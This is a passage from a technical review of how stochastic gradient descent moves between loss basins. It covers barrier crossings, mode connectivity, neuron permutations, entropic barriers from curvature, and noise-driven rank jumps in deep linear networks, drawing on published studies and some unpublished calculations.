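In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) looked for barrier crossings along the path of the run itself. They computed the loss on all the training data at ten points between the weights before and after each step, and counted a crossing whenever the loss at some point in between was higher than at both ends. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, they found no crossings in the first or tenth pass through the data, 5 in the 25th and 13 in the 100th, out of 450 steps each time. The last two counts for ResNet-56 were 2 and 23. The late barriers in the VGG-11 run were tiny compared with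 the loss at that stage.

Xing and colleagues found that, for most of training, the loss fell and then rose again within a single step, as if the run had jumped from one wall of a valley to the other. The valley floor rose and fell along the way, but the run stayed above the bumps. They concluded that a large learning rate carries SGD over barriers that would obstruct a run closer to the floor.

However, their count can miss a real crossing. The second derivative of the loss along a step is a sum of curvatures, each weighted by the square of the step's component in that direction. Suppose a saddle has curvature −1 along the escape route and 10 across it. If a step moves at least a third as far across as along, the positive term is larger and the loss dips in the middle of the step, even as the run passes over the saddle. The later splitting experiments avoid this problem because they compare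 final networks instead of detecting crossings as they happen.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared training with the behaviour of glasses, materials whose molecules get stuck in disordered arrangements when they cool. They measured how far the M weights of a network move between time t_w and a later time t_w + t:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) ∑ᵢ [wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t)]²

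While the loss was falling, the weights moved more slowly the longer training had lasted, an effect physicists call *ageing*. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. The curves tracking the weights' movement from different starting times then roughly coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, as they would for diffusion along a flat valley floor.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared neural networks with a model glass that, when cooled suddenly, stays in high, wide minima and would take exponentially long to get lower. The networks reached almost zero loss in an ordinary run. They also slowed down in the same way as a network with 10,000 hidden units in one layer, whose loss is thought to have no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore attributed the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions and concluded that barrier crossing played no apparent role.

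A network with only 10 hidden units behaved differently. Its loss levelled off above zero and its weights showed glassy dynamics, which suggested that it was stuck in poor minima. Language models also keep a loss well above zero, so it isn't obvious that the results for the large image networks apply to them.

Later work only partly supports the comparison. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about 10,000 small networks and looked for *caging*, in which a particle rattles among its neighbours for a long time before it breaks free. A run that stayed in a well before escaping might likewise show a plateau in how far its weights have moved. They found no caging, whether or not the network was large enough to fit its data exactly, although they did see ageing at low temperatures. They used uniform noise because minibatch noise is too irregular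 for these measurements, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SGD. They also found that even when a network was large enough to reach zero loss, whether it did so depended strongly on its initial weights and its path through weight space.

### Fine-tuned models and their behaviour

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a new task, so all runs start from the same trained weights. In image models, these runs often stay within one linearly connected region. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned pairs of copies on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, alterations of up to 1% of the initial size left a barrier of 0.00 between the copies. The copies still ended about 40 units apart in weight space, and an alteration a thousand times smaller separated them almost as far. Tiny differences therefore changed a run's path,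 but only within the connected region.

Language models were less stable. Longer pre-training sometimes raised the barriers for MultiBERT, a set of BERT language models with saved checkpoints. On two tasks about whether one text supports another, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the final checkpoint, after two million steps. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed a similar trend when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems.

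Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pre-training overfits the model and makes it brittle, citing the final checkpoint's lower accuracy before fine-tuning. This evidence is thin because, on one of the two tasks, all three checkpoints scored close to chance before fine-tuning, between 44% and 54%. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did best, at 91%.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connect such barriers to differences in behaviour. They examined 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in their data order and the random initial weights of their last layer. For each pair of models, they found the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them. They then grouped the models by these barriers, without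 using information about their behaviour.

The models formed two clusters, well connected within each but separated by high barriers. The clusters did almost equally well on ordinary test questions, averaging 84.4% and 83.9% accuracy. They differed on sentence pairs that use the same words but have different meanings, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The larger cluster answered 30% of these correctly on average, and the smaller one, with 12 models, answered under 10% correctly. The models in the smaller cluster largely ignored word order, while those in the larger one made more use of sentence structure. The barriers in training loss also predicted this difference.

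Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters when they fine-tuned models to recognize duplicate questions, and they compared the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the worse cluster drifted toward the better one, while those near its centre moved closer to the centre and became more firmly separated from the better one. Over this period, a run's early position often determined which strategy it ended with, which is an example of path dependence.

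The sharpness of a minimum predicted generalization poorly, so selection for flatness does not readily explain the clusters. Reordering the units did not remove the straight-line barrier between them. But Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path of nearly constant loss from one cluster to the other, so the barrier doesn't show that runs had to pass through higher loss to switch clusters. Fine-tuning on the duplicate questions lasted only three passes through the data, which left little time for diffusion along such a path.

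The clusters also depend on the task, the model and the training method. On a grammar-judgment task, only one of 48 models was disconnected from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Training the last layer first and then the whole network removed most of the clustering in BERT. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) suggests that modern language models may have fewer barriers because they have more weights than they need to fit their data, but the results for OLMo-1B show that barriers can persist at that scale.

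### Pre-training with different seeds

Researchers have also trained language models from scratch with different random seeds, which set the initial weights, the data order or both. These comparisons show how much the outcome varies, but not when a run settles.

The final loss usually varies very little between runs. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs per setting of a model with 111 million weights showed very small differences in validation loss, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not recover. The fifty runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), with models of 14 to 410 million weights, also followed highly consistent courses, apart from a few outliers.

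Other abilities can vary much more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was relatively stable. The benchmark differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Some of them may come from different solutions with the same loss, although noisy benchmarks would also produce a spread.

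There is also evidence that the effect of the seed can fade. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed when predicting the next token. After an initial uniform phase, the predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Reconverging models needn't have moved to the same basin, because separate basins can contain nearly the same function. Agreement was weaker on rare words, so models that mostly agree may still differ in uncommon situations.

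### Whether loss had any part in the early choice

The loss affects a run's early route through its slope, which SGD follows at every step. That slope shows how quickly the loss falls near the current weights, which may have little to do with how low it eventually gets. Suppose one solution starts to reduce the loss within a thousand steps and ends at 2.001, while another takes ten thousand steps to start helping and ends at 2.000. A run that settles within the first few thousand steps will probably reach the first solution. The gap of 0.001 doesn't affect which solution the run reaches, because it appears only after the run has settled.

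Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at initialization led training to a different outcome, even though the two copies ended with almost identical losses. The outcome can therefore depend on something other than final loss. Because neither outcome was clearly better, the experiment is limited in what it can show about whether training tends to reach better outcomes.

The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found are a better test because they differ slightly in quality. On MNLI, 88 of the 100 runs ended in the cluster with the higher average accuracy. The drift on duplicate questions was also toward the better cluster. Yang and colleagues found that test loss fell before the freezing, which is further evidence that runs can move to better solutions while they can still change basins.

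These results are compatible with loss having some influence, but they don't isolate its effect. They concern accuracy or loss on held-out data, while SGD responds to the training loss. The pre-trained weights may also lie closer to the larger cluster, in which case most runs would end there even if the two clusters were equally good.

If the early phase lasted long enough for runs to reach equilibrium between two regions of equal curvature under uniform noise, then by the odds formula, odds of 88 to 12 would require a loss gap of about 2D, where D is the noise strength just before the runs settled. This is the gap at that stage of training, which may be smaller than the final gap or even favour the other solution.

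## The view that low-loss paths leave no barrier to cross

The splitting experiments found high barriers between networks that separated early, but only on the straight line between them. In 2018, two research groups independently found curved paths that avoid nearly all of that increase in loss. If such paths connect most solutions, the basins are largely not separate, and a training run could move from one solution to another without crossing a barrier.

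### Curved paths between trained networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path between two trained networks whose highest loss is as low as possible. They borrowed a method called AutoNEB from molecular physics, which works on a chain of intermediate networks, or *pivots*:

1. Place a few pivots at equal distances along the straight line between the two networks.
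2. Move each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it can't slide along the chain into one of the minima.
3. Measure the loss between neighbouring pivots, and add a pivot wherever it is well above a straight-line estimate.
4. Repeat, lowering the learning rate in stages.

They connected ten networks of each architecture, trained from different random initial weights. The solutions were distinct, since any two of the deeper networks had sets of misclassified test images that overlapped by at most 70%. The table lists some of the average training losses. Its last column gives the earlier ceiling on the odds for a loss gap of 0.001, in a run with t/τ₀ = 10⁶, uniform noise and equal curvatures.

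| Network | Data set | Loss at the minima | Highest loss on the path | Ceiling on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2045 | 0.2086 | 29 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 3.2 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0101 | 0.0808 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 1.06 |

The barriers are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima belong to one connected region of low loss. But most of the barriers in the table are more than ten times as high as a loss gap of 0.001, high enough to keep a gap of that size from having much effect. Under the power law of Mori and colleagues, the ratio of the losses matters rather than their difference, and for DenseNet-40-12 the loss on the path is eight times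 the loss at the minima.

The true barriers may be lower than these figures because the search gives only an upper bound. Draxler and colleagues expected the search to find lower paths with better settings. They also report that deeper and wider networks have lower saddles. The loss at the saddle is lower in these networks, but the saddle's height above the minima follows no such simple trend in the table.

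For most of training, the run's loss is higher than the highest loss on the low-loss path. The training loss of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell below that level only after 104 of 136 epochs. The run could not necessarily cross freely before then, because noise spreads the excess loss over a huge number of directions, and only the part along the escape route helps the run cross.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a simpler search. They joined two trained networks w₁ and w₂ by the curve

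φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t from 0 to 1

and trained only θ, the point that bends the curve. Each step picks a random t and moves θ so as to lower the loss at φ(t). For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the training loss, which includes a penalty on large weights, was 0.04 at the ends. It rose to 2.57 on the straight line but never exceeded 0.04 on the curve. The worst test error was 90% on the line, equivalent to random guessing, and 7% on the curve. A chain of two straight segments with a single bend worked nearly as well.

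The only language model in these experiments was a small recurrent network that predicted the next word. Its test perplexity rose from 79 to 616 along the straight line and from 79 to 84 along the curve. The smaller rise corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.06, which is large compared with a gap of 0.001, although this is test loss, not training loss.

These curves pass through networks that compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along a curve, and the test error was as low as when they combined the predictions of two independently trained networks. The curves are also not unique, since two searches between the same endpoints found bends far apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional regions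 of low loss that join many trained networks.

Spare capacity may explain why such paths exist. Draxler and colleagues illustrate this with a network that uses two hidden neurons, A and B, to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). Swapping A and B gives an equally good network, but every path between the two versions passes through networks that misclassify at least one input. Adding a third neuron, C, removes the barrier because the network can then give the right answer throughout the swap. C first takes over B's function, so B can change into a copy of A. A can then take over that function from C, and C drops out.

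*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a theorem that for some networks, under very mild assumptions, the weights with loss below any chosen level form one connected set. Where this holds exactly, the two wells described at the start can't exist, because a run at the worse minimum could reach the better one without its loss ever rising above the starting value.

### Reordering the neurons

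Many loss barriers on the straight line between two trained networks arise because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and nothing makes independent runs settle on the same one. Averaging the weights of two networks then mixes units with unrelated functions.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most SGD solutions have no barrier on the straight line between them once their units are suitably reordered. They proved this only for random initial weights in a wide network with one hidden layer. Their main evidence is indirect. They made many copies of a single solution by randomly shuffling its units, and found that the barriers between these copies resembled those between independently trained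 networks. The resemblance held across more than 3,000 trained networks, and a search for better orderings reduced the barriers in both groups similarly.

In a linear network, which has no nonlinear step between layers, the order of the hidden units alone can create a barrier. Suppose the network multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, both square matrices, and the loss is zero only when W₂W₁ equals an invertible matrix M. At any minimum, W₁ must then be invertible too, so its determinant is either positive or negative. Any path from one sign to the other passes through a determinant of zero, where W₂W₁ can't equal M and the loss must rise. But swapping two hidden units changes the sign without changing the function. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in networks of this kind, with any number of layers, any two minima can be connected after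 reordering hidden units. Both sides of the barrier contain the same functions, so a training run loses nothing by staying on one side.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) found good orderings for practical networks within seconds or minutes. Their fastest method reorders one network's units, layer by layer, to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. It removed the barrier completely on MNIST and for wide versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

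The method also failed in several cases. On CIFAR-10, reordering did not remove the barrier for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 of ordinary width. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't connect networks early in training, and they constructed a pair of solutions, unlike those SGD finds, that no reordering connects. Reordering also failed to remove the barriers for the BERT clusters and the slightly altered copies described in the last section.

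A good ordering may exist even when a search fails to find one. Ainsworth and colleagues note, for example, that other researchers connected networks at initialization by using the ordering found at the end of training. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, find that as a two-layer network widens, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, in a double-descent curve.

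The formal version of the conjecture states that each solution A has one reordered copy, π(A), that is connected to every other solution in the set by a straight line of low loss. Any two networks B and C in the set are then connected, without being reordered themselves, by a low-loss path with one bend, which runs from B to π(A) to C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this consequence and notes that it doesn't seem to follow from weaker versions of the conjecture, in which the reordering depends on the pair.

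SGD doesn't reorder a network's units by itself. But if a reordered copy of B lies in A's basin, a run near A could learn B's function without leaving that basin, even if A and B look far apart. The run could then, in principle, drift to the better of the two solutions.

### How fast a run drifts along a valley

Even without a barrier, a small loss gap gives only a weak push. Let the loss fall evenly by δ over a valley of length ℓ. The slope is δ/ℓ, so gradient descent moves at that speed and needs a time of

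ℓ²/δ

to travel the whole length. The two VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected were 50 apart in weight space, and their curve was about 1.55 times as long as the straight line. If the loss fell by 0.001 along such a curve, the trip would take about six million time units, or 60 million steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 would reduce this to about six million steps. A run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has 78,000.

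Noise can move the run along the valley faster, but it pushes equally toward both ends. With uniform noise of strength D, spreading over the valley's length ℓ takes about ℓ²/(2D) steps. This is shorter than the time above only if D is greater than δ/2, and then the final odds in favour of the lower end, e^(δ/D), are below about 7 to 1. At D = 0.01, spreading takes three million steps and the final odds are 1.1 to 1.

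These times are long, but a training run is still much more likely to move between two solutions through a valley than over a high barrier, provided that nothing else pushes it back.

### Curvature along the path

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Luca Di Carlo, Chase Goddard and David Schwab argue that a low-loss path can still have a barrier. They trained Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and connected pairs of the trained networks with AutoNEB. The loss dropped between the first and second pivots, then stayed roughly constant along the interior of the path. The curvature, measured by both the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues, kept rising toward the interior. For the path they examined in detail, the whole measured spectrum shifted upward.

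The search algorithm may be partly responsible for this rise in curvature. AutoNEB minimises loss without accounting for curvature, while SGD reached the endpoints under noise that may have biased it towards flat regions. Because so many low-loss paths exist, a different search might find a flatter one. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they also find a similar rise on straight lines between networks that separated late in training, where AutoNEB is not used.

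### Why rising curvature pushes a run back

Di Carlo and colleagues explain the effect with a valley that has two weights:

V = ½g(y)x²

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero. The curvature across the valley is g(y), so a larger g means steeper walls. Uniform noise of strength D makes x fluctuate, and for a fixed y the variance of x settles at D/g(y).

The slope along the valley is ½g′(y)x², which is zero on the floor but not on the walls. If x fluctuates much faster than y moves, one can replace x² by its average. The mean force on y is then

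−½g′(y) · D/g(y) = −(D/2) · d ln g/dy

The run therefore drifts along the valley as if it were on a landscape with height

V_eff(y) = (D/2) ln g(y)

The paper gives this without the factor of ½ because its averaged equation drops the ½ from V. The equilibrium density, which is proportional to exp(−g(y)x²/(2D)), confirms that the ½ belongs there. Integrating the density over x gives a factor of g(y)^(−1/2), which equals exp(−V_eff/D) only if V_eff includes the ½. Omitting it doubles the force but doesn't change its direction.

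The rise in V_eff is an *entropic barrier*. Under uniform noise, the average loss is D/2 everywhere along the valley. The run spends less time in the narrow part because fewer nearby weights have low loss there.

Real networks have many stiff directions, and each adds its own term to V_eff. If the curvature doubles in k of them, the odds of finding the run at the top rather than at the bottom fall by a factor of

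2^(−k/2)

With k = 20 the factor is about a thousandth, and with k = 100 it is 10⁻¹⁵. The noise strength D cancels out because weaker noise lowers the entropic barrier and the run's ability to climb it by the same proportion. The crossing time therefore changes only in proportion to 1/D, rather than exponentially as with an ordinary barrier.

### Noise that grows with the curvature

Minibatch noise is stronger in stiff directions, which changes the result. The calculation below is unpublished. It keeps the same valley but uses C ≈ H/B as the covariance of the noise across it.

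As in the bowl that Jastrzębski and colleagues analyzed, the variance of x settles at η/(2B), whatever the curvature. The mean force along the valley is therefore

−½g′(y) · η/(2B) = −(η/4B) · g′(y)

and the effective height is

V_eff(y) = (η/4B) · g(y)

With many stiff directions, g becomes the sum of their curvatures, Tr(H), and V_eff equals the average loss in such a bowl. In this version, a noisy run has a higher average loss in sharper stretches of the valley, even though the loss on the floor stays the same.

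The formula makes it possible to compare the entropic force with a difference in loss. The run drifts toward the flatter end of a stretch, even uphill, if

(η/4B) · ΔTr(H) > ΔL

With a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 16, a rise of 100 in the trace outweighs a loss difference of up to 0.03.

Climbing back the other way depends on the noise along the valley. Suppose that noise is as strong as in a direction with curvature ε. Its strength is then ηε/(2B), and the odds of being at the top fall by a factor of

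exp(−ΔTr(H)/(2ε))

The learning rate and batch size cancel again. If the trace rises by 10 and ε is 0.1, the factor is e⁻⁵⁰, so a run on a nearly flat path would almost never cross even a modest rise in curvature.

Lowering the learning rate shrinks the entropic barrier in proportion, so a small loss gap could eventually exceed it. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the same rise of 100 in the trace adds only 0.0003 to the barrier, less than a loss gap of 0.001. But the run also moves more slowly, and would take at least 30 billion steps at that learning rate to cover the length of the VGG-16 curve.

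### Models placed on the path

To measure the force directly, Di Carlo and colleagues started models partway along a path and trained them with SGD. An ordinary run soon drifted off the path, so they let SGD take 15 steps at a time and then moved the weights to the nearest point on the path. Moving them back after every step would have removed the effect, because the change in steepness influences the run only after several steps on the walls of the valley.

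The models drifted back to the nearer endpoint, and those that started farther from it took longer. They kept moving toward it over the last stretch, where the loss rises. Small batches and large learning rates made the return faster, even when time was measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both versions of the calculation predict this.

The return time grew roughly exponentially with the batch size B, a stronger dependence than either version predicts. A force proportional to 1/B would by itself make the return time grow in proportion to B. The uphill stretch could account for some of the difference. As the batch grows, the entropic force weakens but the opposing slope stays the same, so the net force shrinks faster than 1/B.

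Adam and SGD with Nesterov momentum brought the models back faster than plain SGD. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that these optimizers respond more strongly to changes in curvature. But momentum lengthens the effective step, about tenfold when the momentum coefficient is 0.9, and Adam rescales every step. Neither the number of steps nor the paper's time measure corrects for this, so part of the difference may be due to faster movement.

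These experiments are good evidence of a force along the path, but they give little evidence of where an unconstrained run would go, because the constraint removes nearly all the directions in which a network could move. An unconstrained run that left the path might return to its old minimum, or it might reach the other one by a flatter route. The experiments also cover only image classifiers.

Di Carlo and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that shared the early part of their training, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. For each pair, they divided the highest value on the straight line between them by the lowest, once for the loss and once for the largest curvature. The ratio was larger for the loss when the networks separated early, but larger for the curvature when they separated late. The curvature still had a bump after the loss barrier had mostly disappeared.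 They infer that entropic forces matter more in the later stages of training, when the run settles into its final region.

The two ratios don't show which barrier is harder to cross, though. Doubling the loss from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same ratio as doubling the curvature, but the effects can be very different. It would be fairer to compare the rise in loss with (η/4B) times the rise in the trace.

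### Directions without noise

The essay *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives another reason to doubt that runs drift freely along valleys. It analyzes the case where the noise is proportional to the Hessian and so vanishes along *degenerate* directions, which have no curvature.

The essay studies models with one or two weights, whose output is a polynomial in the weights multiplied by the input. The labels contain random errors, so the gradients on individual examples differ even at the minimum. One such model has the output uvz, where z is the input and u and v are the weights. If the correct output is zero on average and z has variance 1, the average loss is ½v²u² plus a constant. This is the valley above, with g = v². The gradient on a single example is proportional to (v, u), so on the floor, where u = 0, all the noise points across the valley. The noise pushes the run onto the walls,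 where the slope moves it toward smaller v and the valley is flatter. In the essay's simulations, runs zigzagged along a valley in this way until they approached its flattest point.

Now let the output be u²vz. The floor is still at u = 0, but the gradient on every example is proportional to (2uv, u²), which is zero there. A run on the floor has no noise in any direction and can't move. In the essay's simulation of a valley that was degenerate in both directions, runs stopped near the floor and stayed a constant distance from the flattest point, although no barrier blocked them.

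These toy results apply to a network only where its gradient noise fades along the path. If moving along the path leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, as some rescalings of the weights do, no batch can produce a gradient in that direction. If the movement improves some examples and worsens others by the same amount, the average loss is flat but individual batches still push the weights back and forth. An image classifier that fits all its training examples almost perfectly is closer to the first case, because every example's loss is near zero along the whole path. A language model still has a substantial loss on many tokens, so one solution can be better on some tokens and worse on others than another solution, and the noise along the path between them can persist. The essay notes that large language models usually stop training before they converge, so they may never settle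 on a valley floor.

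## Whether escapes happen within the length of a training run

Most of the theories so far predict that noise eventually carries a run over any finite barrier, but they differ on whether this happens before training stops. Theorems bound the waiting time, and researchers have observed runs changing basins in a few small networks.

### How long the search takes

The 2024 analysis by Azizian and colleagues gives every minimum i an energy Eᵢ. Over a very long run, the share of time that SGD spends near the minimum is roughly proportional to

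exp(−Eᵢ/η)

The energy Eᵢ is calculated from the quasi-potential, which measures the difficulty of each transition. Eᵢ is the lowest total difficulty of any network of transitions that connects every other minimum and saddle to minimum i. With uniform Gaussian noise of variance σ², it reduces to 2L/σ² plus a constant, where L is the loss at the minimum, and this gives the odds from Kramers' formula. The theorem describes the eventual shares but not how many steps a run needs to approach them.

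The 2025 paper by Azizian and colleagues supplies the missing time. For any small ε, once the learning rate is low enough, the mean number of steps to the lowest minimum lies between

exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η)

where E depends on the loss surface, the noise and the starting point. The margin ε matters in practice. If E/η is 20 and the theorem fixes it to within 5%, the number of steps is still uncertain by a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

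As in the earlier three-minimum test function, E depends on the hardest-to-escape trap that the run may fall into. In a made-up version, the best well has a loss of 0.10, the middle well 0.30 and the well at the wrong end 0.20. The pass from the middle well to the best well is at 0.50, and the pass from the middle well to the wrong end is at 0.40.

A run that starts in the middle has to climb 0.20 to reach the best well but only 0.10 to reach the wrong one, so it usually falls into the wrong one first. Getting back to the middle then takes a time of order exp(0.20/D). From there the run reaches the best well only about once in exp(0.10/D) attempts and otherwise falls back. The total time is of order exp(0.30/D), the same as for a single climb from the bottom of the wrong well to the higher pass. At D = 0.02, this exponential factor is 3.3 million, compared with 22,000 for the direct climb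 of 0.20.

In the experiment by Azizian and colleagues, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against 1/η had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97. The waiting times formed two groups, one for runs that crossed directly and one for runs that fell into the trap first. The mean waiting time can therefore be far longer than the wait of a run that crosses directly.

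The theory also covers surfaces whose bad minima, the ones that aren't global, are shallow. E is then at most about 2/σ² times the largest climb the run may face, so it shrinks as the bad minima get shallower. If every minimum is global, E is zero and the search time no longer grows exponentially with 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite results that some networks have no bad minima if a hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, N. With hidden layers of only about √N units, the bad minima can be made arbitrarily shallow. For a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, √N is about three million, but its layers are typically thousands of units wide. These results therefore leave open whether language models have deep bad minima.

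All these theorems assume that the noise acts in every direction and that every transition has finite action. The second assumption can fail in networks that multiply several layers of weights together.

### Jumps that only lower the rank

A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so the weights affect the output only through the product A of those matrices. The *rank* of A is the number of independent features the network uses. *Weight decay* adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, which pulls every weight toward zero. With three or more layers, this penalty creates separate minima at which A has different ranks.

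*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies deep linear networks trained on *matrix completion*, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. It proves that if the weight decay λ is small enough, and the learning rate is small enough given λ, SGD can jump from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank but never back. For each rank r of at least 1, every run eventually enters a region around the minima of rank r or less and stays there.

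The loss doesn't determine the direction of these jumps. One example is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, 0.25 at the lower left and a missing entry at the upper right. Filling in 4 gives a matrix of rank 1, while a small number gives rank 2. For a three-layer network, the penalty is 3λ times the sum of the completed matrix's singular values, each raised to the power ⅔. This is about 7.9λ for the rank-1 solution and 5.9λ for the best rank-2 solution. When λ is small, both fit the known entries almost perfectly, so the rank-1 solution has the higher total loss. SGD can still jump from the rank-2 solution to the rank-1 solution, but not back. Under uniform noise, a run could cross in both directions and, at low noise, would spend most of its time at the rank-2 solution.

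The proof of the downward jump relies on a streak of luck. SGD trains on one known entry at a time, drawn at random. If every draw for T steps comes from the same r columns, the other columns receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks their weights until the rank has fallen to r. For a d × d matrix, this gives

P(rank at most r after T steps) ≥ (r/d)^T

where T is about 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50, and for a jump to rank 1 in the 2 × 2 problem the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

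The observed jump came far sooner than the bound suggests. At the first of these settings, a three-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer fell to rank 1 near step 2,000. Wang and Jacot copied the network at various times before and after the jump and trained the copies further with the weaker weight decay and lower learning rate. The copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry, but the earlier ones did not. This is good evidence that the run had changed basins, because under weaker noise each copy should settle in the basin it was already in. But the jump doesn't test whether SGD moves toward a higher loss, since the strong weight decay during the noisy phase changes the losses of the two solutions.

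With 0.1 in place of 0.25, which makes the problem harder, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. In another test, the learning rate and weight decay alternated between high and low values. All the jumps came during the high periods, even in runs that had settled during a low one.

Wang and Jacot had to search for a problem where jumps were neither immediate nor too rare to see, and they warn that the average wait "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that SGD draws examples with replacement. With the usual shuffling, an unbalanced streak has to fit within an epoch (one pass through the data), which is only three steps in the 2 × 2 problem.

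### A reported escape to higher rank

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) report a jump in the opposite direction in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on data with two features, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. Strong weight decay first pushed the network to rank 1, where it used only the stronger feature. They then reduced the weight decay to a level at which a rank-2 minimum also exists. The network stayed at rank 1 for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly moved to rank 2. Networks that started from random weights reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs.

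A network starting from rank 0, where it had learned neither feature, took more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank 1 and more than 10,000 in total to reach rank 2. In a separate series of runs, the logarithm of the escape time from rank 1 rose linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, B/η (R² = 0.991). Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that minibatch noise drove the network over a barrier, as Kramers' formula describes.

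The two sets of experiments differ in several ways. The table gives weight decay as the coefficient of half the squared weights so that the values are comparable.

| | Wang and Jacot | Ersoy and Wiesner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Three known entries of a 2 × 2 matrix | 512 random samples with two features |
| Batch | 1 entry, drawn with replacement | 64 samples, 8 batches per epoch |
| Weight decay | 0.2 | 0.32 |
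| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Observed jump | Rank 2 to rank 1, near step 2,000 | Rank 1 to rank 2, near step 44,000 |

There is no formal contradiction, because the theorem is proved only for matrix completion and applies only when the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, without specifying how small. But the reason upward jumps are impossible seems to apply to both networks.

Suppose each of the three layers passes on the second feature with weight w, so that its strength in the whole network is w³. The gradient on one layer's weight contains the product of the other two, so one step of SGD is approximately

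w → w − ηβw + ηgw²

Here β is the weight decay, and g is the strength of the feature in the current batch, which averages 0.8. Weight decay shrinks w in proportion to w, while the push from the data, including all its noise, is proportional to w². When w is small enough, weight decay exceeds this push on every batch. With batches of 64, g has a standard deviation of about 0.16. At β = 0.32 and w = 0.2, the weight would grow only on a batch with g above 1.6, five standard deviations above the mean. At w = 0 there is no noise, and the quasi-potential for leaving rank 1 is infinite.

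In this simplified model, the second feature should have vanished long before epoch 5,500, leaving nothing for the noise to amplify. The escape from rank 0 is even harder to explain, because if all the weights in a three-layer linear network are zero, every gradient is zero on every batch. Either some of the feature survived in the starting weights, or something other than minibatch noise helped the network escape. The model follows only one feature and assumes balanced layers, so a direct simulation would be a better test.

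The stated weight decay raises another problem. In this model, the loss that the second feature contributes is

½(w³ − 0.8)² + (3β/2)w²

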